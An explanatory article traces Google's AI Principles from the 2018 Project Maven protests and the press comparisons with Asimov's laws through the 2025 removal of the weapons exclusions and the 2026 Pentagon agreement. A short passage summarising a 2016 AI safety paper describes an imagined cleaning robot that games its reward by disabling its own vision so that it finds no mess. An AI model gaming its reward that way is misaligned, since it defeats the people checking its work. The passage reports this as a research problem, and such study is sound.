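# Google's 2018 AI Principles and the press comparison with Asimov's laws

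## How Google's AI Principles came to be compared with Asimov's laws

Google's AI Principles are the company's published policy on how it develops and uses artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced them on 7 June 2018 in *AI at Google: our principles*, a post on the company blog. He listed seven objectives for Google's work on AI, such as safety and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of technology the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google removed the list of excluded technologies when it rewrote the policy on 4 February 2025.

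Within days of the announcement, several news outlets had presented the principles as Google's version of the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that robots follow in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Pichai had mentioned neither Asimov nor robots. He was responding to Google's employees, thousands of whom had objected that spring to a contract with the Pentagon. The comparison can still be checked, because it is a claim about what kind of rules Google had written.

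### Project Maven and the staff letter

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up the analysis of drone footage with AI, according to The Washington Times (2018). Google supplied machine-learning technology that identified objects and people in the images. The company said that the software flagged images for human review and that its purpose was to save lives. Many employees were thinking about how the military would then use the results, which could help it aim drone strikes. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) placed the analysis within the Pentagon's "targeting workflows". Google had taken the work through a contractor, ECS Federal of Virginia. Executives played it down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

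Word of the contract began to spread inside Google in late February 2018, and the technology site Gizmodo made the contract public in March. By 4 April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest to Pichai, as Shane and Wakabayashi reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (2018). The letter, reproduced in South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018), demanded that Pichai cancel the project immediately and "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

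That second demand comes closest to being the origin of the AI Principles, though the letter may not have been the only cause. When the contract was first reported, Google had told Gizmodo that it was already drafting "policies and safeguards" for its use of machine learning. By the middle of May the staff had still not seen them. Gizmodo (2018) then reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven and that nearly 4,000 had signed the petition, a story that Fortune (2018) picked up on 14 May. Two days later Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018) put the number of signatures above 4,000, the figure that June reports tend to repeat. Some of those resigning objected to any use of AI in drone warfare. Others thought that executives had stopped listening, and one employee said that the ethical concerns "should have been addressed before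 we entered this contract".

The Associated Press (2018) reported that on 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, wrote that the company hoped to head off a rebellion. Pichai published his post six days later and met the letter's demands only in part. He ruled out AI for weapons but wrote that Google would continue to work with "governments and the military in many other areas", from cybersecurity to search and rescue.

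### The comparison in June 2018

Asimov first set out the Three Laws in "Runaround", a short story that *Astounding Science Fiction* published in March 1942. Brooklyn Law School's *The New Laws* reproduces the wording. Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being", and it must not let anyone come to harm through inaction either. Under the Second Law, it "must obey the orders given it by human beings" except where they "would conflict with the First Law". Under the Third Law, it "must protect its own existence" as long as doing so "does not conflict with the First or Second Law". The laws are therefore ranked, and a robot obeys a lower law only where the higher ones allow it.

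Asimov himself was relaxed about how the laws were worded. In a recording played on HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), he says the robot takes orders from "qualified personnel" and protects itself because it is "an expensive piece of equipment". The podcast's presenter says people who raise machine ethics are often told that Asimov has already solved the problem. That reputation may be why reporters used his laws to explain Google's principles.

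The day after Pichai's post, the technology site Engadget published *Can Google keep its promises on building ethical AI?*, which described Pichai as "releasing his own version" of Asimov's laws. The article opens with Maven and then goes through the seven principles one at a time, and much of its criticism is sensible. The writer asked who at Google would decide that benefits outweigh risks, and what penalty the company would face for breaking its own rules. On human control, the writer thought the problem was "the person with the authority to use it", which is close to what the Maven protesters had been arguing. But the article ends by saying that no apology will be enough when "a sentient AI slips its bounds" and crushes humanity in a robot uprising. This is presumably a joke, but it still gives readers the wrong idea of the dispute. The employees objected to what the drone software would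 help people do when it worked as ordered, not to the possibility that it might rebel.

Threatpost, a computer-security news site, relied more heavily on the comparison. Its article opens with the machine tyrants of the *Matrix* and *Terminator* films, calls Google's principles "the equivalent of Isaac Asimov's three rules of robotics", and jokes that with seven of them Google had gone "four better". It quotes the Three Laws in full and treats the principles on social benefit, safety and accountability as a reply to the "dark robotic overlord trope". It then cites warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, and describes two Facebook chatbots that drifted from English into their own shorthand. The real controversy, Project Maven, comes up only near the end, after a good deal of science fiction. It gets two sentences, in a discussion of the Electronic Frontier Foundation,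 a digital-rights group that had opposed the contract and now wanted independent reviewers to check that Google kept its word.

The Mercury News, the San Jose newspaper, made the comparison in a subheading, but the article itself was more practical. It quoted Irina Raicu, director of internet ethics at Santa Clara University, whose comments are recorded in the university's *Google CEO* (2018). Raicu noted that others, including the military, can use AI for purposes its developer never intended, and asked what responsibility the developer still has after releasing the product. Her question concerns a company and its customers rather than a robot's obedience.

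Two other outlets contrasted the laws with Google's principles, but had opposite opinions of the laws. The Independent, a British news outlet, called the laws a cornerstone of real AI ethics and misquoted the first one. Android Police, a site for users of Google's phone software, dismissed them as "pie in the sky science fiction abstractions" and praised Google's principles as "real guidelines" by comparison. Android Police's view follows Pichai's own pitch fairly closely, since he had written that the principles "are not theoretical concepts" and called them concrete standards.

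Much of the coverage did not mention Asimov. *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018), from the French news agency AFP, led with the military question and covered the staff protest in its third paragraph. AFP also mentioned fears that robotic systems could "spin out of control", but did not develop the point. The agency's fuller story, *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* (Charpentrat and Lever, 2018), gathered reactions, including a different comparison from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Calo thought the principles owed more to Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who judged acts by their consequences, than to Immanuel Kant, who judged them by duty.

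At Fortune, Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, also began with weapons and surveillance. He asked which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose" and whose norms of surveillance Google had in mind. Kelleher also wrote that "dozens" of workers had resigned, but Gizmodo, whose reporters had talked to several of them, said about a dozen, which is the safer figure. Digital Trends summed up the compromise in its headline, *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. The harshest of these pieces, The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018), argues that the story would make sense if Google had written a policy and then followed it, but the military work came first.

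Nobody appears to have counted how many reports on the principles mentioned Asimov's laws, so it is hard to tell how common the comparison was. The articles above show that fairly large outlets made it in June 2018, but not that it was the dominant way of telling the story. A wire report like AFP's may well have reached more readers than all of them combined.

### Google's earlier "laws of robotics"

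The press had already credited Google with laws of robotics two years before, on weaker grounds. On 22 June 2016 Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced a technical paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. In that paper Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, dealt with accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of a machine-learning system. They described five open problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

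- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster route.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for an office free of mess, so it disables its own vision and finds no mess.
- Scalable oversight: people can check only now and then whether the robot has thrown away something that mattered to someone.
- Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
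- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists five questions about how to build a robot, not instructions for the robot to follow, and acknowledges that they are far from answered. To prevent side effects, for instance, a designer might penalise the robot according to how far the room has changed from its initial state. But the robot would then resist every change, including those that people make. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stood still, but this fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, since suddenly doing nothing would then be harmful. Olah called the five problems "long-term research questions" and "minor issues today".

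The business magazine Fast Company nevertheless headlined its story *Google creates its own laws of robotics*. Its writer quoted Asimov's three laws and then introduced Google's own set of, "if not laws, then guidelines on how robots should act". The hedge shows that the writer had noticed the mismatch, but the headline has no such qualification. 9to5Google made the same claim in its headline, *Google formulates real-life version of Asimov's three laws of robotics*, and listed the five questions accurately below it.

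ITPro, a British trade site, took the comparison furthest. Its article *Read Google's five rules for human-friendly AI* presented the five problems as five rules "superseding" Asimov's. It reworded some of them as instructions, so the question of how to make exploration safe became a rule that AI "needs to avoid damaging objects in its environment". The site's writer also said the rules were meant to avert a future in which robots rule over humankind. Amodei and colleagues had deliberately left out such scenarios because they thought these invited speculation without precision.

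The press also compared another paper with Asimov's laws that month. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had developed a way to interrupt a learning system without the system learning the wrong lesson from the interruption. Templeton (2016), in *Google's developing its own version of the Laws of Robotics*, described the method as less a kill switch than a blind spot. The research did not require the comparison with Asimov. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* and MIT Technology Review both accurately described *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a set of problems for researchers to work on.

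In the last week of June 2016, the press compared Microsoft's rules for AI with Asimov's laws, this time with some basis, because chief executive Satya Nadella had cited Asimov in the essay that set them out. The essay listed six "musts" for AI and four for human beings. Boyle (2016), in *Microsoft's CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI*, combined the two lists and called them laws, and Digital Trends repeated the label in *Microsoft CEO's 10 Laws for AI (and humans, too)*. A Gizmodo writer thought Nadella's rules fell short of Asimov's, but conceded that no real-world safety rules "can really live up to" the Three Laws.

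The Verge published the most careful reading of Nadella's list, in an article that MacSurfer carried. The writer observed that Asimov's laws are rules for robots to obey, whereas Nadella was addressing the people who build AI, and that the laws had loopholes to make the stories interesting. In 2018, a writer at Android Police came close to making the first point by noting that Google meant its principles for "engineering and business decisions".

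## What the 2018 principles committed Google to

Pichai wrote the principles as promises about Google's own conduct, some much firmer than others. His post sets out seven objectives that Google's AI should meet, four factors for judging how people are likely to use a technology, and a list of AI applications that Google said it would not pursue.

The objectives are the least binding part of the principles. Google promised to "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people", to "strive" to make accurate information available, and to "aspire to high standards of scientific excellence". It could keep these promises by trying, even if the outcome was bad. A few objectives are worded more firmly. One says that Google's AI "will be subject to appropriate human direction and control", but McGregor and Ng (2018) complained in *Google's new principles on AI need to be better* that Google had not explained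 who decides what is appropriate, or on what basis. The objective on social benefit includes a decision rule, under which Google would proceed where it believed that the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides".

The four factors come under the last objective, which concerns what other people do with Google's technology. Google said it would consider how close a technology is to a harmful use, whether it is unique or widely available, how large its impact would be, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something custom. It set no thresholds, but the factors suggest that Google should scrutinize a custom system available nowhere else most closely and a general-purpose tool least.

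### The four exclusions

In the exclusion list, Google stops saying what it will try to do and states that it "will not design or deploy" AI in four areas. Any leeway comes from the qualifiers in each entry.

Google first ruled out "technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm". The word "overall" means that harms are weighed against benefits, so a technology that hurts some people and helps many more may cause no overall harm. Google then said that where there was a "material risk of harm" it would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and would add safety constraints. This repeats the weighing test and adds a duty to include safeguards, so the entry excludes little beyond what the objective on social benefit already excluded.

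The weapons entry is the only one that comes near a flat ban, because it excludes a weapon however large its expected benefits. It covers weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly" help injure them. The word "implementation" extends the entry to technology designed for a harmless purpose but mainly used to injure people. "Principal" leaves out products that only occasionally help to injure someone, and "directly" leaves out work several steps removed from the injury. A system that shoots down missiles might not count either, since its purpose is not to injure people. Even so, Peter Asaro, a media scholar at the New School in New York who had co-written an academics' letter against Google's military work, called the pledge "really strong" in *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, a page from Stanford's Center for Internet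 and Society.

Asaro was less happy with the entry on surveillance, which excludes only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked. In Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*, he noted that countries still argue over the norms for espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2018) similarly argued that Google could treat spying on other countries' citizens as the norm, because many countries routinely do it. It wanted Google to commit to the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, a civil-society standard for surveillance, or, preferably, to avoid building AI surveillance systems altogether.

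Google gave a partial answer four years later. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* reported that the company had worked with Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human-rights consultancy, to find the minimum norms that acceptable surveillance must meet: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. These were fairly close to what the EFF had asked for. But Google was still piloting the framework, and it conceded that the concept of norms can mean different things to different people.

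The last entry excludes technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The EFF objected to "widely accepted" because nobody had settled how many of those principles apply to AI, especially in military work. It wanted Google to help settle this. In its analysis *Google*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 welcomed the principles as a good effort but called the approach to excluded applications "ill-defined".

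McGregor and Ng objected more fundamentally that a company cannot weigh benefits against risks where human rights are at stake, because it may not help some people if doing so infringes other people's rights. Google could have answered that human rights law also involves some weighing, since a state may, for instance, limit privacy if the limit is necessary and proportionate. It could also have cited the entry on human rights, which applies in addition to the weighing test. But that entry concerns a technology's purpose, and McGregor and Ng noted that human rights standards also cover effects. If a project has a lawful purpose but harms people's rights as a side effect, its approval depends on the weighing test, so their objection largely stands.

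Two other passages limited what Google had given up. After the exclusion list, Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the armed forces in areas including military recruitment, training and veterans' healthcare, and would "actively look for more ways" to help them. He also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". A later version, Google's *AI Principles*, said of the exclusions that "this list may evolve". Google had therefore never promised to keep the list permanently, and it removed the list in 2025.

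### Would the principles have excluded Project Maven?

Whether the wording rules out Maven depends mostly on the phrase "directly facilitate". Google's description of the work suggests that it does not. C4ISRNET (2018) reported that a Google spokesperson said in March 2018 that the company was providing tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson added that the software was "for non-offensive uses only". In June Google's cloud division called the work "low-res object identification". On this account, software that labels a truck in drone footage injures nobody. An analyst checks the label, someone else decides whether to act on it, and much of the footage presumably leads to no strike.

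In the protesting employees' view, the later steps count too, so if the military uses the labels to find people to strike, labelling is part of the strike even with human review. Facilitating an injury means helping to bring it about, so it is no defence that somebody else fires the missile. Google could still argue that its help was indirect, or that injury was not the principal purpose. To settle either point, a reviewer would need to know what the Pentagon did with the labels and how often, and the cloud division acknowledged in its post that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology".

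The wording probably permits Maven, and Google seems to have read it that way. A company representative told The Verge, whose report Techyes reproduces, that Google would likely not have joined the project had the principles existed earlier. The representative said the work was hypothetically permitted but too close for comfort. The cloud division also committed to finishing the existing contract in a way "consistent with our AI principles", which makes sense only if it thought the remaining work could comply. The employees had asked for a policy that would rule out such contracts, but the principles left Google to decide how cautious to be.

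### How Google applied the principles

The EFF's main concern was who would apply the principles. It wanted independent review with some public accountability, and warned that people would otherwise have to rely on the company's "internal, secret processes". BloombergQuint's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) likewise said a crucial question was who would decide whether Google had kept its commitments. McGregor and Ng added that the principles gave people no way to bring a claim if Google's AI harmed them.

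Google made the decisions internally but published a fair amount about the process. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), any employee could request a review, and a central team also searched research plans and customer deals for risky projects. Reviewers worked out which principles applied, compared the project with earlier cases, and proposed changes. In its one-page outline, *The AI Principles Review Process*, Google compared this use of precedent to case law. A council of senior executives decided the hardest cases and could stop a project. Google's cloud division had a separate committee of four senior executives for custom AI deals. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), all four had to agree.

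The review process grew quickly. VentureBeat reported that Google had completed more than 100 reviews by December 2018, and Google's progress updates for 2019, 2020 and 2022 each mention hundreds more. The central team started with about half a dozen full-time employees. By 2022, more than 200 people across the company worked full-time on responsible AI practices, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. These figures don't show how many projects Google refused, but the 2022 update says that reviewers approved most projects for launch, provided that the teams applied their suggestions.

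Some reviews did cost Google business or held back its research:

- Facial recognition: in 2018 the executive council backed a proposal not to sell a general-purpose tool. Google later offered one that recognises only celebrities, and only to media companies it had vetted.
- Synthetic speech: Google published a paper on adapting a speech system to new voices but withheld the code and models, because people could use them to deceive. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* describes the decision.
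- Credit: in 2019 a cloud committee decided against a product for judging creditworthiness, because it could disadvantage people by race or gender. Google later paused all custom work of this kind. A Reuters report in Claims Journal (2021) describes one lending project that the cloud unit turned down after weeks of discussion.
- Emotion analysis: the same report found that Google had blocked new features for analysing emotions, for fear of cultural insensitivity.
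- Image generation: Google did not release Imagen, its text-to-image model, in 2022, partly because the model reproduced social stereotypes.

The creditworthiness case is probably the best evidence that the principles had some force, since Google turned away paying customers and cited the objective on unfair bias as its reason. But these cases concern bias, deception and privacy, so we can learn little from them about the weapons entry. According to the 2022 update, reviewers applying the weighing test estimated a risk by multiplying the size of a harm by its likelihood and frequency. They also counted the harm of not launching, such as patients going without a useful diagnostic tool. Counting that harm is reasonable for medicine, but it gives every project an extra argument for going ahead.

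Google's clearest refusal of military work came in October 2018, when it declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles". But the spokesperson also said that Google lacked government certifications for parts of the work, and Fortune (2018) reported that the company disliked the plan to give the whole contract to one supplier. It is hard to tell whether the principles alone would have kept Google out.

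On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Statt, in The Verge, thought the company wanted people to see as "a kind of independent watchdog". One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Nearly 2,500 employees petitioned for her removal over her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment, and Google dissolved the council after little more than a week, according to *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* (Johnson and Lichfield, 2019). Google said it had not consulted enough on what expertise the council needed or what its role would be. The company continued to hire outside experts for particular reviews, such as BSR for celebrity recognition, but this fell short of the independent review that the EFF had wanted.

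### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. The contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). These terms made the principles hard to apply, regardless of what Google's reviewers thought of a given use.

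Before it signed the Project Nimbus contract, Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use its software, according to an internal report described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). The report warned that Israel could use Google's cloud services to facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank. BSR, which Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI and machine learning from the Israeli military. The Intercept had reported in 2022 that Google offered its full set of AI tools to Israeli state customers, including the Defence Ministry.

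Google defends Nimbus by saying that it is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence, and that it is subject to Google's usual terms of service and acceptable use policy, which prohibit uses that can cause death or serious harm. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli government overview of the contract, according to which only "adjusted" terms apply. Israel's Finance Ministry keeps those terms confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far they differ from Google's standard ones. A Google spokesperson said that "nothing has changed" and declined to comment on the adjusted terms.

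On 30 October 2024 an employee asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how the company made sure that the Nimbus contract was consistent with the AI Principles. Walker replied that the contract was for public cloud work and that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy covered everything on that cloud. This did not really answer the question, because those documents set rules for customers, while the employee had asked about the rules Google set for itself.

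Google could have based a better defence on the 2018 wording. Cloud computing is a general-purpose tool whose principal purpose is not injury, so selling it to a government with a military does not obviously breach the weapons entry. The four-member deal committee reviewed only custom AI that went beyond Google's generally available products, so it may never have needed to consider services from the standard catalogue. The objection is stronger under Google's promise to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications". Google had said in 2018 that it could not control every use of its technology, but with Nimbus it accepted a contract that took away much of the control it would otherwise have had.

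The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that Google employees had worked from the early weeks of the war in Gaza to give Israel's military access to the company's latest AI (article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). In 2024, Google fired more than 50 employees after protests against Nimbus.

In a complaint filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August 2025, a former employee alleged more specifically that Google had broken its own rules on weapons and surveillance in July 2024. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes documents attached to the complaint. Someone using an Israeli military email address had asked for help making Gemini, Google's AI model, more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Google's support staff made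 suggestions and ran internal tests, and the customer later said the problem had resolved itself. The complaint links the work to Gaza but cites no specific evidence of a link.

The task closely resembles Maven, except that the objects now expressly included soldiers. Google denied any breach, saying it had given standard help-desk information to an account that spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The Post noted that Google's video-tracking service is free for the first 1,000 minutes and then costs 15 cents a minute. If the customer was using that service, $200 would have paid for about 22 hours of footage beyond the free allowance. That is little for an army, but it could still matter to the people in the video. Google's answer also relies on scale, which is one of the four factors for judging likely uses, but the exclusion list has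 no exemption for small accounts.

The whistleblower called Google's ethics reviews "robust" in general but said that the company had applied a double standard to Israel and Gaza. Google never gave the principles legal force, but the whistleblower argued in the complaint that breaking them misled investors because Google had included its policies in federal filings. The SEC declined to comment, and a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation.

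## What the 2025 revision removed and what followed

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its seven objectives and the exclusion list with three broad principles: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment", and "collaborative progress, together". Google kept Pichai's 2018 post online and added a note at the top directing readers to the new version, *Our AI Principles*. The new version has no list of applications the company will not pursue, and it does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance".

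### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Ruled out if their main purpose or use is to injure people | Deleted |
| Surveillance | Ruled out if it violates internationally accepted norms | Deleted |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Softer: oversight meant to "align with" those principles |
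| Human control | AI "will be subject to appropriate human direction and control" | Softer: "appropriate human oversight" |
| Explanation and appeal | "Appropriate opportunities" for both | Deleted, though "feedback mechanisms" remain |
| Benefits and risks | Benefits must "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Kept: benefits must "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
| Innovation | Not a separate objective | Added, as the first principle |
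| Intellectual property | Absent | Added: respect for these rights |

The weighing test survived almost word for word, except that Google now weighs benefits against "risks" rather than "risks and downsides". ConductAtlas' *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*, a record from a site that tracks companies' terms, shows the test still in the policy on 24 September 2026. But the test now applies to more projects. Under the 2018 policy, a reviewer who decided that a project was a weapon had to reject it, whatever good it might do. The reviewer can now approve the same project if its expected benefits are large enough. For instance, a missile guidance system might pass because it is expected to deter a war. Removing the entry on "overall harm" made much less difference, because that entry mostly repeated the weighing test.

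The revision also weakened the wording on human rights, though less obviously. Google now promises oversight and due diligence in line with what users want, "social responsibility", and accepted principles of international law and human rights. It does not rank the three, so it is unclear which takes priority when a user's goals conflict with someone else's rights. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) dismisses this as an "almost meaningless" reference and calls the old commitment "clear and bold". In 2018, however, the EFF and ARTICLE 19 complained that the old commitment was vague.

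Some of the coverage exaggerated what Google had given up. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes the old surveillance entry correctly, but its headline presents the entry as a promise to avoid all surveillance. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* says the deleted section "prohibited military use", although Google had said in 2018 that it would keep working with the armed forces.

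### Google's reasons and the objections

Demis Hassabis, who was chief executive of Google DeepMind until August 2026, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. The post also covered the company's annual progress report and its framework for testing advanced models. They did not mention the exclusion list or explain why Google removed each entry.

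Hassabis and Manyika gave general reasons for the revision. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that was becoming as pervasive as mobile phones. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published frameworks that companies could follow. They also described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership", which they thought democracies should win. They therefore argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

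The point about general-purpose technology has some merit, since the maker of such a tool cannot foresee everything customers will do with it, but the 2018 policy already allowed for this by referring to a technology's "principal purpose" and distinguishing general tools from custom systems. The new principles omit that distinction, though Hassabis and Manyika kept it in their post. They named no outside framework that rules out weapons.

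The following week, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Hassabis told Axios, "Our values and our intent has not changed." He thought the difference was that capable models were now widely available, including Chinese and open-source ones, and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He thought Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited", and gave defence against cyber and biological attacks as examples. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but noted that some countries were building them.

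These arguments are in slight tension. If models are a commodity, it matters less whether Google helps an army or refuses to. Google also did not need to delete anything to work on cyber defence, which Pichai had listed in 2018 among the areas where the company would keep helping the military. The competition with China is a better argument for the change, because it could justify work that the old weapons entry ruled out. Hassabis did not say what work of this kind he had in mind.

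His statement about values may well be sincere, and it is consistent with the deletion, since a company can drop a promise without changing its intentions. But people ask for promises partly because they cannot check intentions and because the people in charge may change. Hassabis told Axios that Google had "the right committees" and the right senior people to think such trade-offs through. Outsiders have to take that on trust, as the EFF warned in 2018.

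Critics mostly expected Google to use its new freedom. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, said the company would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, urged Google to honour its earlier commitments and noted that President Trump had just overturned his predecessor's order on AI safety. The timing is suggestive, but it is not evidence of Google's motive. In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi called the decision a "dangerous precedent".

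Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) notes that although it was never clear how far Google had followed the old principles, its employees could at least cite them when they objected to a project. It concludes that voluntary rules are no substitute for law. However, the European Union's AI Act restricts several kinds of AI surveillance but leaves out military uses, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted. Those uses still come under humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians.

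Google continued to present the principles as its working rules. In February 2026, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) introduced a report on how the company was applying them to products and research. PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* quotes the report's description of them as "north star standards". Two months later, Google signed an agreement that tested the revised policy fairly directly.

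### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google. It then pressed companies to let it use their models on classified networks without the usual restrictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In response, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and, as Nolan reported in Fortune, ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

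Google followed on Monday 27 April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), a Pentagon official confirmed the agreement, and a Google spokesperson said the company had amended its existing contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets a customer's own software call on Google's models. The detailed terms are less certain. They come from The Information, a technology news site, which cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relays them:

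- Permitted uses: the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Stated limits: both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control".
- Decisions: Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Safety settings: Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

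If the report is accurate, the stated limits do little to bind the Pentagon. Legal experts told Nolan that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation. The wording also leaves out surveillance abroad and allows autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human oversight, and the Pentagon would presumably decide what is appropriate. Even within the US, the experts said, officials can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which would amount to mass surveillance in practice.

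Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, thought the terms would require Google to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He also thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on domestic surveillance, but warned that other parts of the contract might undermine that guarantee.

The 2018 exclusion list might not have prevented this agreement. Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone, so Google could have argued, as it could with Project Nimbus, that selling access to it was not weapons work. But armed forces use classified networks for tasks including mission planning and weapons targeting, and permission for "any lawful" purpose seems to cover both. Under the old policy, Google would have had to explain why a model that helps choose targets does not "directly facilitate injury", which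 it has not had to do since February 2025.

Google still has to apply the weighing test, but the agreement makes this hard. On a classified network, Google may not know what the Pentagon is using the model for, so its reviewers would have to guess how large, likely or frequent any harm might be. A DeepMind researcher complained anonymously to Nolan that staff were building systems for uses they could not see or verify. The researcher said models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone, but was more worried that companies would find such permissive terms hard to tighten once the models improved.

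Google defended the agreement by telling Reuters that it still shared the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. It also said that offering its commercial models through an API, on "industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible way to support national security. This second defense relies on the models being a standard product rather than a custom one, which is less true if Google must change its safety filters on request.

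On 21 October 2026 Google told the BBC that it reviews contracts against its AI Principles. It quite possibly reviewed the Pentagon agreement too, since the current principles contain nothing that would have required a reviewer to reject it. Google withdrew from the bidding for one military drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its reviewers can still stop military work that is plainly about weapons. They have less information to judge by when a customer buys general access and keeps the uses secret.

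### Why the staff protest failed

Hundreds of employees tried to stop the agreement before Google signed it. In a letter to Pichai, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), they wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". They asked him to refuse all classified work because they saw no other way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with inhumane uses. Bloomberg reported on the letter on 27 April, the day Google signed. More than 600 people signed the letter, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. One researcher told Nolan that signatures later reached about a thousand.

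Several employees left:

- Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent months campaigning against a deal. As Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, recounts, he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment. He left on 9 June 2026.
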